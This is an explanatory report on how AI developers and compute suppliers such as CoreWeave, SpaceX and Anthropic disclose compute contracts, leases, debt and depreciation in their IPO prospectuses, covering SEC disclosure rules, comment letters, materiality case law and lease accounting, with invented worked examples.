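# How AI companies disclose compute commitments, debt and depreciation when they sell shares to the public

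## The companies, their compute contracts and the accounts that record them

Before a company first sells shares to the US public, in an initial public offering (IPO), it has to file a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. The form contains the prospectus, which describes the company's business, risks and finances to potential shareholders. For companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), the biggest cost is usually compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

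AI companies commit to compute years ahead. They can buy capacity from a cloud company, lease chips or buildings, have a separate company borrow the money and buy the chips, or, less often, buy the chips themselves. The accounting depends on the arrangement, so two companies with similar future payments can publish quite different accounts.

Four companies provide most of the evidence so far. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, listed its shares in March 2025. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, followed in June 2026, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed in November 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has filed a draft that is not yet public.

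### Who supplies compute and who pays for it

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI train models and sell access to them, and buy most of their compute from other companies. The largest sellers are the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out machines in data centres they own. Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon's cloud arm more than $100 billion over ten years, according to the investor's website inter.capital.

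CoreWeave is one of a newer group of companies that do little except rent out AI chips. Garfinkle (2025) reported in *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025’s first big tech IPO* that it had 250,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs) in 32 data centres at the time of its S-1. Its revenue had grown from $16 million in 2022 to $1.92 billion in 2024. Microsoft accounted for 62% of the 2024 figure, although it has a vast cloud of its own.

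Further up the chain, Nvidia is the leading supplier of GPUs, and Google develops its own AI chips with the semiconductor company Broadcom. Data-centre landlords provide the building, cooling and grid connection, and they measure what they let in megawatts. One of them, TeraWulf, has let roughly 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus on a twenty-year lease, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter series by capefearadvisors on Anthropic's obligations, which cites a TeraWulf filing of July 2026. Lenders also finance these arrangements, but they do not always lend to the AI developer itself. A separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, according to the same newsletter.

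These roles overlap a good deal. Nvidia sold chips to CoreWeave, owned 1.21% of its shares and was also one of its customers. SpaceX develops AI through xAI but also rents capacity to Anthropic, a competitor, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though inter.capital reports that either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice. Broadcom helps supply the Google chips and, according to capefearadvisors, has guaranteed $29 billion of the debt of the company that owns them.

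Amazon's position is the most complicated of these. It sells compute to Anthropic, and between 2023 and 2025 it invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. It has also offered Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and it holds an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more. Some of the money that Anthropic pays Amazon may therefore have come from Amazon. This is not improper, but it means that a supplier's sales and a developer's funding are not independent evidence of demand.

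### One chip, from purchase to bill

The figures in this example are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy. A chip-rental company buys one AI chip, with its share of the server and cabling around it, for $40,000. The chip maker and the server builder get their money more or less at once. The rental company puts in $10,000 of its own and borrows $30,000 at 10% interest, with the chip and the customer's contract as security for the lender. (This is ordinary practice in the business: CoreWeave had raised $12.9 billion of such asset-backed debt by the end of 2024.)

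The rental company installs the chip in a landlord's data centre and pays $3,000 a year for space, power and cooling. It then rents the chip to an AI developer at $2 an hour, so a developer that reserves it for all 8,760 hours in a year pays $17,520. In the first year, the rental company pays $3,000 to the landlord and $9,000 to the lender ($3,000 of interest and $6,000 of the loan itself). That leaves $5,520 for staff, overheads and the return on its own $10,000.

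The developer runs its model on the chip and bills its customers, typically by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. If customers pay $25,000 over the year for the work done on this chip, the developer has $7,480 left for research, salaries and everything else.

Everyone in this chain gets paid as long as the final customers stay. The lender expects payments for five years and the developer may have reserved the chip for three or four, but those customers can often leave next month. If half of them leave, the developer's income from the chip falls to $12,500 while its bill stays at $17,520. If the developer then fails to pay, the shortfall passes to the rental company and then to the lender.

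### Three statements for one small company

Public companies report their finances in three linked statements. The income statement shows the revenue of a period, the costs of earning it, and the resulting profit or loss. The cash flow statement tracks money in and out over the same period under three headings: operating (running the business), investing (buying long-lived assets) and financing (borrowing, repaying, selling shares). The balance sheet shows what the company owns and owes on one date, and the difference between them, called equity, which belongs to the shareholders.

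Larch is an invented AI developer that begins its first year with $100 million in cash from its shareholders and nothing else. It pays for compute in several ways, and the table shows the effect of each event on its accounts.

| Event in year one ($ million) | Income statement | Cash flow statement | Balance sheet at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers pay 60 | Revenue of 60 | +60 operating | Included in cash |
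| Larch rents cloud capacity, uses it and pays 30 | Expense of 30 | −30 operating | No separate entry |
| Larch pays 25 for staff and other costs | Expense of 25 | −25 operating | No separate entry |
| Larch buys 1,000 chips for 40 on the first day | Depreciation of 8 | −40 investing | Chips at 32 |
| Larch borrows 20 at 10% on the first day | Interest of 2 | +20 financing, −2 operating | Loan of 20 |
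| On the last day, Larch signs for 200 of cloud capacity over the next four years | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Result** | **Loss of 5** | **Cash falls by 17** | **Cash 83, chips 32, loan 20, equity 95** |

The cloud rental is the simplest case. Larch has used up the capacity by the end of the year, so the whole cost is an expense of that year.

The chips will still be working next year, so charging all $40 million at once would understate Larch's result this year. Instead, Larch spreads the cost over the chips' useful life, the number of years it expects to use them. With a life of five years and no resale value at the end, the yearly charge, called depreciation, is $8 million. No cash leaves the company when Larch records depreciation, because it paid for the chips when it bought them. Larch can therefore report a loss of $5 million in a year when its operations brought in $3 million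 of cash. Neither figure shows the $40 million spent on chips, which appears under investing cash flows.

The $200 million contract is by far Larch's largest deal of the year, but it appears in none of the three statements. The cloud company has delivered nothing and Larch has paid nothing, so Larch does not owe it anything yet, even though Larch may have no right to cancel. A liability is an obligation that already exists because of something that has happened. The lender's $20 million is a liability because Larch has received the money and must repay it. A commitment is a binding promise to pay for something still to come. Liabilities go on the balance sheet, while commitments to buy goods or services usually appear only in the notes that explain the statements. For an AI developer, the amounts in the notes can be larger than those on the balance sheet.

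A lease falls between these two cases. It is a contract that gives the tenant control over a particular asset, such as a building or an identified set of chips, for a period in return for payment. Suppose Larch leases a data hall for three years at $10 million a year, payable at each year's end. Once the hall is ready for use, Larch has received the right to occupy it, so it records a liability. The amount is less than $30 million because money due later is worth less than money today. Accountants therefore record the present value of the payments. At a yearly interest rate *r*, a payment *P* due in *t* years has a present value of *P* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. At 10%, the three payments are worth $9.1 million, $8.3 million and $7.5 million, which add up to a lease liability of about $24.9 million. Larch also records an asset of similar size for the right to use the hall.

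If Larch has signed the lease but the landlord is still building, none of this happens yet, and the lease stays in the notes with the commitments. AI companies often sign for data centres long before they are finished. TeraWulf is due to hand over its Kentucky capacity across 2027 and 2028, so a tenant with a twenty-year obligation would ordinarily have no lease liability for that space in its 2026 accounts.

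Larch's $200 million commitment is contracted future revenue for the cloud company, which reports it as remaining performance obligations, often called backlog. CoreWeave stated in its S-1 that three of its top five customers had signed for more capacity within a year of their first purchase, adding nearly $8 billion in committed spending. Backlog of this kind is good evidence that customers have signed, but whether they will have the money when the bills arrive has to be judged from their own accounts.

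In 2024, CoreWeave reported operating income of $324 million but a net loss of roughly $863 million. Operating income leaves out interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments, and interest is a central cost for a company that buys its chips with borrowed money.

### The share offerings, March 2025 to December 2026

CoreWeave filed its S-1 on 3 March 2025 and listed on Nasdaq later that month. In the filing, it warned of "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting and said it expected to be fixing them until 2026. These weaknesses could make its early figures less reliable.

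SpaceX made its filing public on 20 May 2026, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and sold its shares in June. It raised $75 billion at first and $85.7 billion in total after the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) used their option to sell extra stock, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

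Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, which lets SEC staff review the document before the public sees it, and announced the submission the same day (Anthropic, 2026). The public version followed on 26 October and showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. Anthropic set the price on 18 November, and trading began the next day. It was the largest IPO on record by initial proceeds, at about $81.3 billion (980 million shares at $83), based on the figures in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Not all of that money is available for compute bills, because existing shareholders sold some of the shares, and Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it receives nothing from those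 sales.

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed an S-1. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company said, adding that it had not decided on timing (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In an interview on 11 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, giving safety as the reason (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, noted that 2027 had been the expected date for months and that earlier explanations had been about valuation and readiness.

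OpenAI's plan to go public has become only slightly more definite since. Its president, Greg Brockman, expects the company to be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). Altman gave no timetable when an interviewer asked on 18 November, according to *Anthropic上市前夕 奥特曼重申OpenAI上市计划 此前曾因安全考量暂缓* (2026), on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney. The most specific date, the first half of 2027, comes from a single small outlet, EconoTimes, which published *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) on 1 December. OpenAI is still raising money privately and has not published its S-1. Outsiders know about its compute obligations from its own announcements, press reports and the filings of companies that do business with it.

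### What to ask of a prospectus

To judge Larch's finances, a reader needs to know how much it owes in total, when the payments fall due and who is legally liable for them. Larch owes the $20 million loan on its balance sheet plus the $200 million in the notes. The balance sheet alone looks healthy because it shows only the loan against $83 million of cash. Larch's contract payments come to $50 million a year, but another contract for the same total might make most of the money due in the last year. If a separate company had borrowed the $20 million and leased the chips to Larch, the loan might not appear on Larch's balance sheet, even though Larch's payments would still be servicing it.

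The figures depend on assumptions. If Larch expected its chips to last four years instead of five, depreciation would be $10 million and the loss $7 million, but its cash would be the same.

Suppose Larch's revenue stays at $60 million a year, the new contract replaces the old cloud rental, and other cash costs do not change. Larch then pays out $77 million a year, $17 million more than it takes in. When the four-year contract ends, it has $15 million left, and if the loan falls due on that date, it needs $20 million.

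## What US law requires a company to disclose before it sells shares

Accounting rules allow Larch to put its $200 million cloud contract in a note, where a hurried reader could easily miss it. Securities law requires further disclosures, mostly under Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements. Investors can enforce these requirements by suing over a prospectus that omits a required fact.

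The SEC does not decide whether the shares are a good investment. A company can sell shares in a business that will probably fail, as long as it describes the business properly.

### The rules that bear on compute

Item 105 of Regulation S-K requires a company to disclose its risk factors, which are the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky, and to explain how each one affects it. A factor is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy. Examples include reliance on a single cloud supplier and a large customer's right to end its contract early. Companies often meet this requirement with warnings that would be true of almost any business. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, found that SpaceX warned in its S-1 of significant capital needs and continuing negative cash flow without putting figures on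 either.

Item 303 covers management's discussion and analysis, in which managers explain the company's results and how it will pay its bills. They must list the material cash requirements from known contracts and other obligations, with the type and timing of each, for the next twelve months and beyond. They must also discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue, income or cash. Larch would have to disclose the yearly cost of its new contract and explain how it will cover the resulting cash shortfall.

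The same item requires a discussion of critical accounting estimates, which involve a lot of uncertainty and have had, or are reasonably likely to have, a material effect on the accounts. The company has to explain why each estimate is uncertain, how much it has changed, and how sensitive the results are to the assumptions behind it, as far as this information is material and reasonably available. Larch could show that sensitivity in one sentence stating how much its loss would rise if its chips lasted four years instead of five. A paragraph saying only that estimating asset lives involves "significant judgment" would not serve the rule's purpose.

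Item 404 requires a company to describe any transaction above $120,000, a tiny sum for companies of this size, in which a related person has a material interest. Related persons are directors, executive officers, their close families, and anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of voting shares. An S-1 generally has to go back three years. Because the 5% test counts only voting shares, a supplier could hold billions of dollars of nonvoting preferred stock without becoming a related person under that test. Amazon's convertible notes in Anthropic turn into this kind of stock, according to capefearadvisors. Accounting standards define related parties more broadly and can also include a party with significant influence over the company.

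Item 601(b)(10) requires a company to file in full, as public exhibits, its material contracts outside the ordinary course of business. AI developers buy compute routinely, so a compute contract normally counts as ordinary and stays private. But the company must file an ordinary contract if the business depends substantially on it, such as a contract to sell the major part of its products or buy the major part of what it needs. It must also file some contracts with insiders and named shareholders, and contracts to buy property or equipment for a price above 15% of the company's fixed assets. The company can redact terms that are not material and that it treats as confidential, often including prices.

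An auditor must audit the annual financial statements in a prospectus, but not those for part of a year. In *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, Scherer (2026) objected that nobody had audited Anthropic's results for 2026, which is true but normal for an offering in November. The auditor's report in an S-1 also does not have to list critical audit matters, which are issues the auditor found especially difficult or subjective. As capefearadvisors points out, those first appear in a new public company's first annual report, well after investors in the offering have bought their shares.

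### The table that the SEC abolished in 2020

Until the SEC amended Item 303 in November 2020, all but the smaller companies had to publish a table of their contractual obligations. The table had fixed columns for when the money was due and separate rows for long-term debt, two kinds of lease, purchase obligations and other long-term liabilities. If we assume that the loan falls due when the cloud contract ends, and leave out interest and the empty rows, Larch's table would have looked like this.

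| Larch's obligations ($ million) | Total | Within 1 year | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 5 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term debt | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Purchase obligations | 200 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| **Total** | **220** | **50** | **100** | **70** | **0** |

The SEC argued for dropping the table mainly because it duplicated the schedules of debt and lease payments that companies already publish in the notes to their financial statements. The table took time to prepare and gave investors little new information. It also required companies to put uncertain payments into columns that implied more precision than anyone had. The SEC preferred a discussion in which managers focus on the important obligations.

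Opponents replied that investors valued having everything in one place, in the same format for every company. They also pointed out, correctly, that US accounting standards require a payment schedule for only some purchase commitments, broadly those that the buyer cannot cancel, that have more than a year to run, and that helped the supplier finance the facilities. Other purchase commitments appeared in the old table but need not appear in the notes, as the SEC acknowledged when it made the change.

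Losing the table probably mattered little for a typical manufacturer. But purchase commitments can be an AI developer's largest obligation, and the argument that the table duplicated other disclosures is weakest for that row. After Anthropic's first public filing in October 2026, Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. A week later, Scherer reported a total of nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, using the notes to an amended version. The two figures may cover different categories, and Anthropic may have signed new contracts in between. A table with fixed definitions would have made it much easier to tell why they differ.

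Companies can still publish the table voluntarily. The SEC may loosen the rules further. In January 2026 its chair, Paul Atkins, opened a review of all of Regulation S-K with the stated aim of removing disclosure that is not material, and asked for comments by April.

### When a fact is material

Almost all of these requirements depend on the word "material", which the Supreme Court defined in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). The case concerned omissions from a document that asked TSC's shareholders to vote on a takeover. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, meaning that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a looser test, that a shareholder *might* consider the fact important, because it feared that companies would protect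 themselves by burying shareholders in trivial information.

That test works well for events that have already happened, but *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) concerned a merger that was still uncertain. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied being in merger talks while they were under way, and shareholders who sold before the merger was announced missed the higher price. The Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and magnitude, considered in light of the company's activity as a whole.

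SpaceX's agreements to rent compute to Anthropic, for example, would bring in $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. Suppose there were a 10% chance that one side would use its right to leave during the coming year (the probabilities here are invented). The expected loss would be $1.5 billion, about 8% of 2025 revenue. If neither side could leave and the only risk were a 1% chance that Anthropic would fail to pay, the expected loss would be $150 million, or less than 1%. The exit clause therefore makes the possible end of the contract more important to disclose. The Court was describing a judgment rather than a formula, and nobody knows these probabilities precisely, but even a small chance of losing a contract this large matters.

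The exit clause also means that the headline value is not guaranteed. The total in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) assumes that both sides stay in the deal through May 2029. Payments over the 90-day notice period come to about $3.75 billion at the full rate. A prospectus that gave the larger figure without mentioning the notice period would have been seriously misleading, and SpaceX disclosed both. The clause reduces the binding commitment for Anthropic, the buyer, but Anthropic could also lose capacity that its customers need.

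Whether information is material depends on the company disclosing it. Google's backlog of hundreds of billions of dollars, for example, includes a very large contract with Anthropic, but Google does not name the customer. No amount is automatically immaterial because it falls below a certain percentage. Accountants often use 5% of income as a rule of thumb, but SEC staff warned in 1999 that smaller amounts can be material.

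Item 303 has a somewhat different threshold for known trends and uncertainties. Managers must ask whether an event is reasonably likely, which the SEC treats as a lower standard than "more likely than not". They must disclose a probable cash shortage even if they hope to raise more money.

### From confidential draft to first trade

A company planning an IPO usually begins by sending the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement. Staff in the Division of Corporation Finance reply with a comment letter asking the company to explain or change its disclosure. The company answers in writing and submits a revised draft, and the exchange can run for several rounds. The first letter usually arrives about four weeks after the company submits its draft. SpaceX submitted its draft on 30 March 2026 and received its letter on 24 April, according to *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026),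 a review of the correspondence by two specialists in financial reporting.

The company then has to file publicly at least 15 days before its roadshow, the series of presentations where it pitches the offering to investors. SpaceX filed on 20 May and released roadshow material on 4 June, exactly 15 days later. The company can keep changing the prospectus during this period. Anthropic announced its price range on 10 November, two weeks after its public S-1, and at that point planned to raise around $61 billion (Law360, *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*). Companies can also issue supplements called free writing prospectuses. SpaceX used one on 5 June to disclose a large compute contract with Google, a week before its shares began trading, which gave investors very little time to consider it.

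A company cannot complete a sale of shares until its registration statement becomes effective. By law, this happens automatically 20 days after filing, so companies include a clause that postpones it until they are ready, as in SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), its second confidential draft. When SEC staff have no more questions, the company asks the SEC to make the statement effective at a chosen time, and the company and its banks set the price.

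The SEC keeps the letters confidential until at least 20 business days after the registration becomes effective. It released SpaceX's on 13 July, 31 days after the shares began trading, and took nearly two months to release those of the design-software company Figma in 2025. If Anthropic's registration became effective on 18 November, the day it set its price, the SEC will not release its letters before about 17 December 2026. Investors therefore had to decide whether to buy shares in the offering without knowing what concerns the SEC staff had raised.

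They could, however, have guessed some of the staff's questions by comparing the confidential drafts, which become public along with the S-1, with the public version. Usvyatsky and McKenna did this for SpaceX in May 2026, and the letters later confirmed several of their guesses, including one about the useful lives of equipment. This method cannot reveal a question that the company answered without changing the prospectus.

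### The staff's letters to CoreWeave

CoreWeave submitted its draft on 16 December 2024. The SEC (2025) replied on 13 January with 30 comments. Some were routine, such as a request for CoreWeave's basis for calling itself "the AI Hyperscaler". Several others were about whether the company could rely on its revenue and pay its debts.

The SEC staff asked CoreWeave to name its three largest customers and to describe the length of their contracts, any material termination terms, and whether the customers had committed to buy or were paying on demand. They also wanted CoreWeave to file its agreement with the largest customer, citing the substantial-dependence exception in Item 601(b)(10). In a related comment, they asked what share of revenue came from committed contracts and how much customers paid in advance. These terms matter because CoreWeave borrows against its contracts, and a five-year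 agreement that the customer can leave after one year is poor security for a five-year loan.

The draft had warned that substantial debt could harm CoreWeave. The staff wanted it to include the size of the required debt payments and the percentage of cash flow that the company would have to spend on interest and principal, which would make the warning useful to investors.

CoreWeave had also disclosed that it depreciated "equipment and software" over 3 to 12 years. The staff asked for a breakdown by type of asset, since the category seemed to include data centres, software, and networking and computer equipment. A range that broad is almost useless for estimating annual depreciation. Depreciation on $12 billion of assets would be $4 billion a year over 3 years, but $1 billion a year over 12.

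The longest exchange was about backlog. CoreWeave had included estimated "variable consideration" in its remaining performance obligations. These are amounts that depend on something not yet settled, such as how much a customer uses. The staff asked what the amounts were, how CoreWeave had estimated them and how large they were in each period. They also asked what period "thereafter" covered, because CoreWeave had used that word for all revenue due more than 24 months ahead.

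CoreWeave submitted a revised draft on 22 January, and the SEC (2025) replied on 5 February. CoreWeave had explained the variable amounts to the SEC staff, who told it to add the explanation to the prospectus. It had also replaced the vague "thereafter" with a statement that it expected to earn substantially all of the remainder over the following 36 months. The staff asked for the percentages due in the third, fourth and fifth years. They also said CoreWeave should stop describing the usual contract term as two to five years if most contracts lasted three years or less, and asked it to quantify its dependence on a few suppliers.

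The next draft, of 11 February, stated that half of the backlog at the end of September 2024 would arrive in months 25 to 60. In a third letter, on 24 February, the SEC (2025) asked for more detail if the amounts were likely to vary much from year to year within that period. The new figure was useful because it showed investors that nearly all of the signed revenue would arrive within five years, while CoreWeave was depreciating its servers over six.

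CoreWeave filed publicly a week later. Its S-1 named Microsoft as its largest customer and gave an expected date for fixing its control weaknesses, as the staff had asked. It did not name the second-largest customer, although The Stack pointed out that the two together provided 77% of revenue. The staff had asked for three customers' names, but did not raise the subject again in either February letter, nor did they return to debt payments or asset lives. Comments are requests, and each letter invited CoreWeave to explain why any of them did not apply, so a comment's absence from a later letter can mean that CoreWeave changed its disclosure or that it persuaded the staff to drop the point.

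### Why SpaceX did not file its contracts with Anthropic

The SEC staff sent SpaceX 56 comments in their first letter. Usvyatsky and McKenna compare this with an average of 22 and a maximum of 45 in a Deloitte sample of 50 recent IPOs. The number is less surprising for a company that combines rockets, satellites, AI and a social network. The staff sent the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase 55 comments in 2020.

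SpaceX signed its agreements with Anthropic in May 2026, after the first draft of its S-1, and disclosed the monthly price in the public version. On 29 May, the SEC staff noted the addition and asked "what consideration you gave to filing this agreement", citing Item 601(b)(10).

According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX based its answer on the 90-day exit, presumably because a business does not depend substantially on a contract that either side can end in three months. This is not very convincing, since dependence is a matter of what happens to the company if the contract ends, and short notice leaves less time to find another customer. SpaceX could have argued more persuasively that it had $18.7 billion in revenue in 2025 without Anthropic. If that revenue stayed the same, the agreements would supply about 45% of the new total, which is close to the "major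 part" in the rule's example but arguably short of it.

The exit clause also changed during the review. In the S-1 of 20 May, which Willison (2026) quotes, either party could terminate "upon 90 days' notice". On 28 May, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, described the deal on X as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that. On 1 June, three days after the staff's letter, SpaceX amended the prospectus to allow notice only "after the initial three-month period", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so the amendment and Musk's description roughly agree. The original wording omitted the three-month condition, which anyone could have checked in the agreements if SpaceX had filed them.

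SpaceX did not file the agreements as exhibits, and its shares began trading on 12 June. In October, Anthropic disclosed larger agreements with SpaceX in its S-1. Neither company could give notice under these before January 2027, so the 90-day exit that SpaceX had relied on in June was no longer immediately available. Anthropic was also more open about its own contracts. It filed 33 exhibits, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes terms from the contracts with Google, Amazon and Broadcom that a summary could easily have omitted.

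### Liability for errors, and the missing forecasts

Section 11 of the Securities Act allows people who bought the registered shares to sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it became effective. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that investors needed to avoid being misled by the rest. They do not have to prove intent to deceive, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, the officers who signed and the underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. The auditor can be liable for the financial statements it audited.

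Suppose Larch sells shares at $20 and fails to disclose that it cannot cancel its cloud contract. The news comes out, the shares fall to $12, and a shareholder sues. The shareholder can claim up to $8 a share, less any part of the fall that Larch can prove had another cause. A shareholder who paid $30 a few days after the offering can also claim no more than $8 a share, because the law doesn't count any amount paid above the offering price.

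Section 11 is especially important when a company leaves out required facts, because it expressly covers such omissions. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence cannot support a private claim for misleading statements under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, even if Item 303 required the information. Investors therefore have a stronger basis to sue over an Item 303 omission in an IPO prospectus than over one in a later annual report.

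Forecasts get less legal protection in an IPO than they do later. In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour that shields companies from private lawsuits over their predictions if they add meaningful warnings or if the investor cannot show that they knew the prediction was false, but it excluded IPOs. A company new to the market has no record of public forecasts for investors to judge the latest one against, and it has a strong incentive to be optimistic when it sells its shares. Courts may still excuse an IPO forecast if its warnings are specific enough, but few companies rely on that, and most leave revenue forecasts out of the prospectus. Investors in an AI company can therefore read about payments that stretch into the 2030s without getting an official estimate of the revenue that would cover them.

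Accounting estimates, such as the useful life of a chip, can be statements of opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement is not untrue merely because it turns out to be wrong. The company can still be liable if it did not believe the opinion, or if it misled investors by omitting facts about the opinion's basis. A company that expected its chips to last six years is probably not liable if they last only four, unless it already had evidence of the shorter life.

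### Requests to stop an offering

On 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's shares began trading, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked Atkins to delay the offering. Her request had a legal basis, because the SEC must consider the public interest and the protection of investors when a company asks it to make a registration effective early. Warren wanted SpaceX to fill gaps in its disclosure about valuation and governance, and the SEC to examine whether index funds were protecting their investors.

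Much of Warren's letter is about SpaceX's price, which the SEC does not set. Her point about xAI is much closer to the SEC's job. Musk controlled both companies when SpaceX acquired xAI earlier in the year, so he was in effect negotiating with himself. Warren asked the SEC to check whether dealings between the companies could have produced misleading accounting or valuations.

Warren also objected to a clause that would send most shareholder lawsuits to private arbitration, and she doubted that it was enforceable. The SEC had long opposed such clauses in IPOs but changed its position in September 2025. If the clause is enforceable, investors with a Section 11 claim may have to pursue it in private, and other shareholders will learn less about what went wrong.

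As far as the public could see, the SEC responded by letting the offering go ahead. On the day of the listing, Warren said the SEC had "greenlit" an IPO with numbers that analysts called nonsensical, in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on SpaceX IPO* (2026). Four days later, the shareholder group SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC that SpaceX had not disclosed the departure of xAI's co-founders after the merger, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The complaint came too late for an SEC comment letter to change what the original investors had read.

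Scherer went further than Warren and asked the SEC to block Anthropic's IPO, partly because of the nearly $900 billion in commitments, a figure Scherer had found in Anthropic's own filing. The SEC can demand a clearer explanation of a commitment, or stop a sale if the prospectus is materially false or incomplete, but it has little ground to intervene just because a properly disclosed commitment is large.

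## Deciding whether a compute contract is a lease or a service

Scherer took the figure of nearly $900 billion from the notes to Anthropic's accounts. A contract for cloud services stays in the notes however long it runs, but a lease goes on the balance sheet when it begins. Companies therefore have to decide for each contract whether they are renting machines or buying a service that uses them.

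US companies decide this under ASC 842, the lease standard of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules. Public companies have applied it since 2019. Before then, a tenant could keep most ordinary leases off its balance sheet, so disputes were about which type of lease a contract was. Nearly all leases now create a liability, so disputes are about whether a contract is a lease at all. In June 2026, before Anthropic's filing was public, Smalera (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1* that the company's three largest known compute obligations could appear as operating leases, purchase commitments or contingencies, and that the choice would determine what investors saw on its balance sheet.

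A contract is a lease if it gives the customer control of an identified asset, whether or not it uses the word "lease". The accounting firm Schneider Downs warns technology companies that contracts for data-centre space, cloud computing and dedicated servers can contain leases. If a cloud contract contains a lease of the servers, the customer must record an asset and a liability for it, according to a guide by Deloitte, which audits CoreWeave.

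### The tests for a lease

The company first checks whether the contract involves an identified asset, such as a building or a particular set of servers. The contract may list the servers by serial number, but they also count as identified if the supplier has only one set that could fulfill the contract.

Contracts for part of a larger asset are harder to classify. *Accounting for Leases Under ASC 842*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO, uses the example of a fibre-optic cable with 15 strands. A customer with the right to use three particular strands has identified assets, because the strands are physically distinct. If the contract is instead for the same capacity anywhere in the cable, the customer has no identified asset unless that capacity is substantially all of the cable's capacity. AI chips are also physically distinct, but many cloud contracts are for an amount of computing and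 let the supplier choose the chips.

Even a named asset does not count as an identified asset if the supplier has a substantive right to substitute another. The supplier must be able to make the swap in practice throughout the contract, and the benefit to the supplier must exceed the cost. The right to replace a broken server is not enough. If the customer cannot readily tell whether the right is substantive, it must assume it is not, which makes doubtful cases more likely to be treated as leases.

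The customer must also get substantially all of the economic benefit from using the asset during the contract. The standard sets no percentage, though accountants often take it to mean about 90%. A developer with sole use of a cluster easily meets this requirement, even if it leaves the machines idle, but it might not if the supplier could rent out the idle machines and keep the money.

Finally, the customer must direct the use of the asset, which means deciding how and for what purpose it is used and being able to change those decisions during the contract. For AI chips, the important decisions are usually which models to run and when. The supplier's staff can handle all the cooling, repairs and security without taking control away from the customer, because that work keeps the machines available but doesn't determine what they do. When the contract or the asset's design fixes the important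 decisions in advance, the customer directs the use only if it operates the asset itself or designed it.

The contract has to pass every one of these tests to be a lease.

### Three ways to rent the same chips

According to the accounting firm EisnerAmper, a company can buy a server, lease it or pay for access to it as a service, and the accounting depends on who controls it. Developers rent AI chips in several ways, and it is much clearer in some cases than in others who controls the chips.

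A developer that rents GPUs by the hour from a large cloud company almost certainly has a service contract. The law firm A&O Shearman describes this model, "GPU as a service", as access to high-end chips without buying or operating the hardware. The supplier picks machines from a large pool and can move the work to others. Another law firm, Morgan Lewis (2026), warns customers that cloud providers may reserve broad rights to retire types of machine, upgrade their infrastructure or migrate workloads. Those rights are a commercial risk for the customer, and they are also evidence to its accountants that the supplier can substitute one machine for another. Substitution generally benefits the supplier, because moving work around lets it fill more of its machines. The developer therefore has no identified asset to control, although it chooses what to run.

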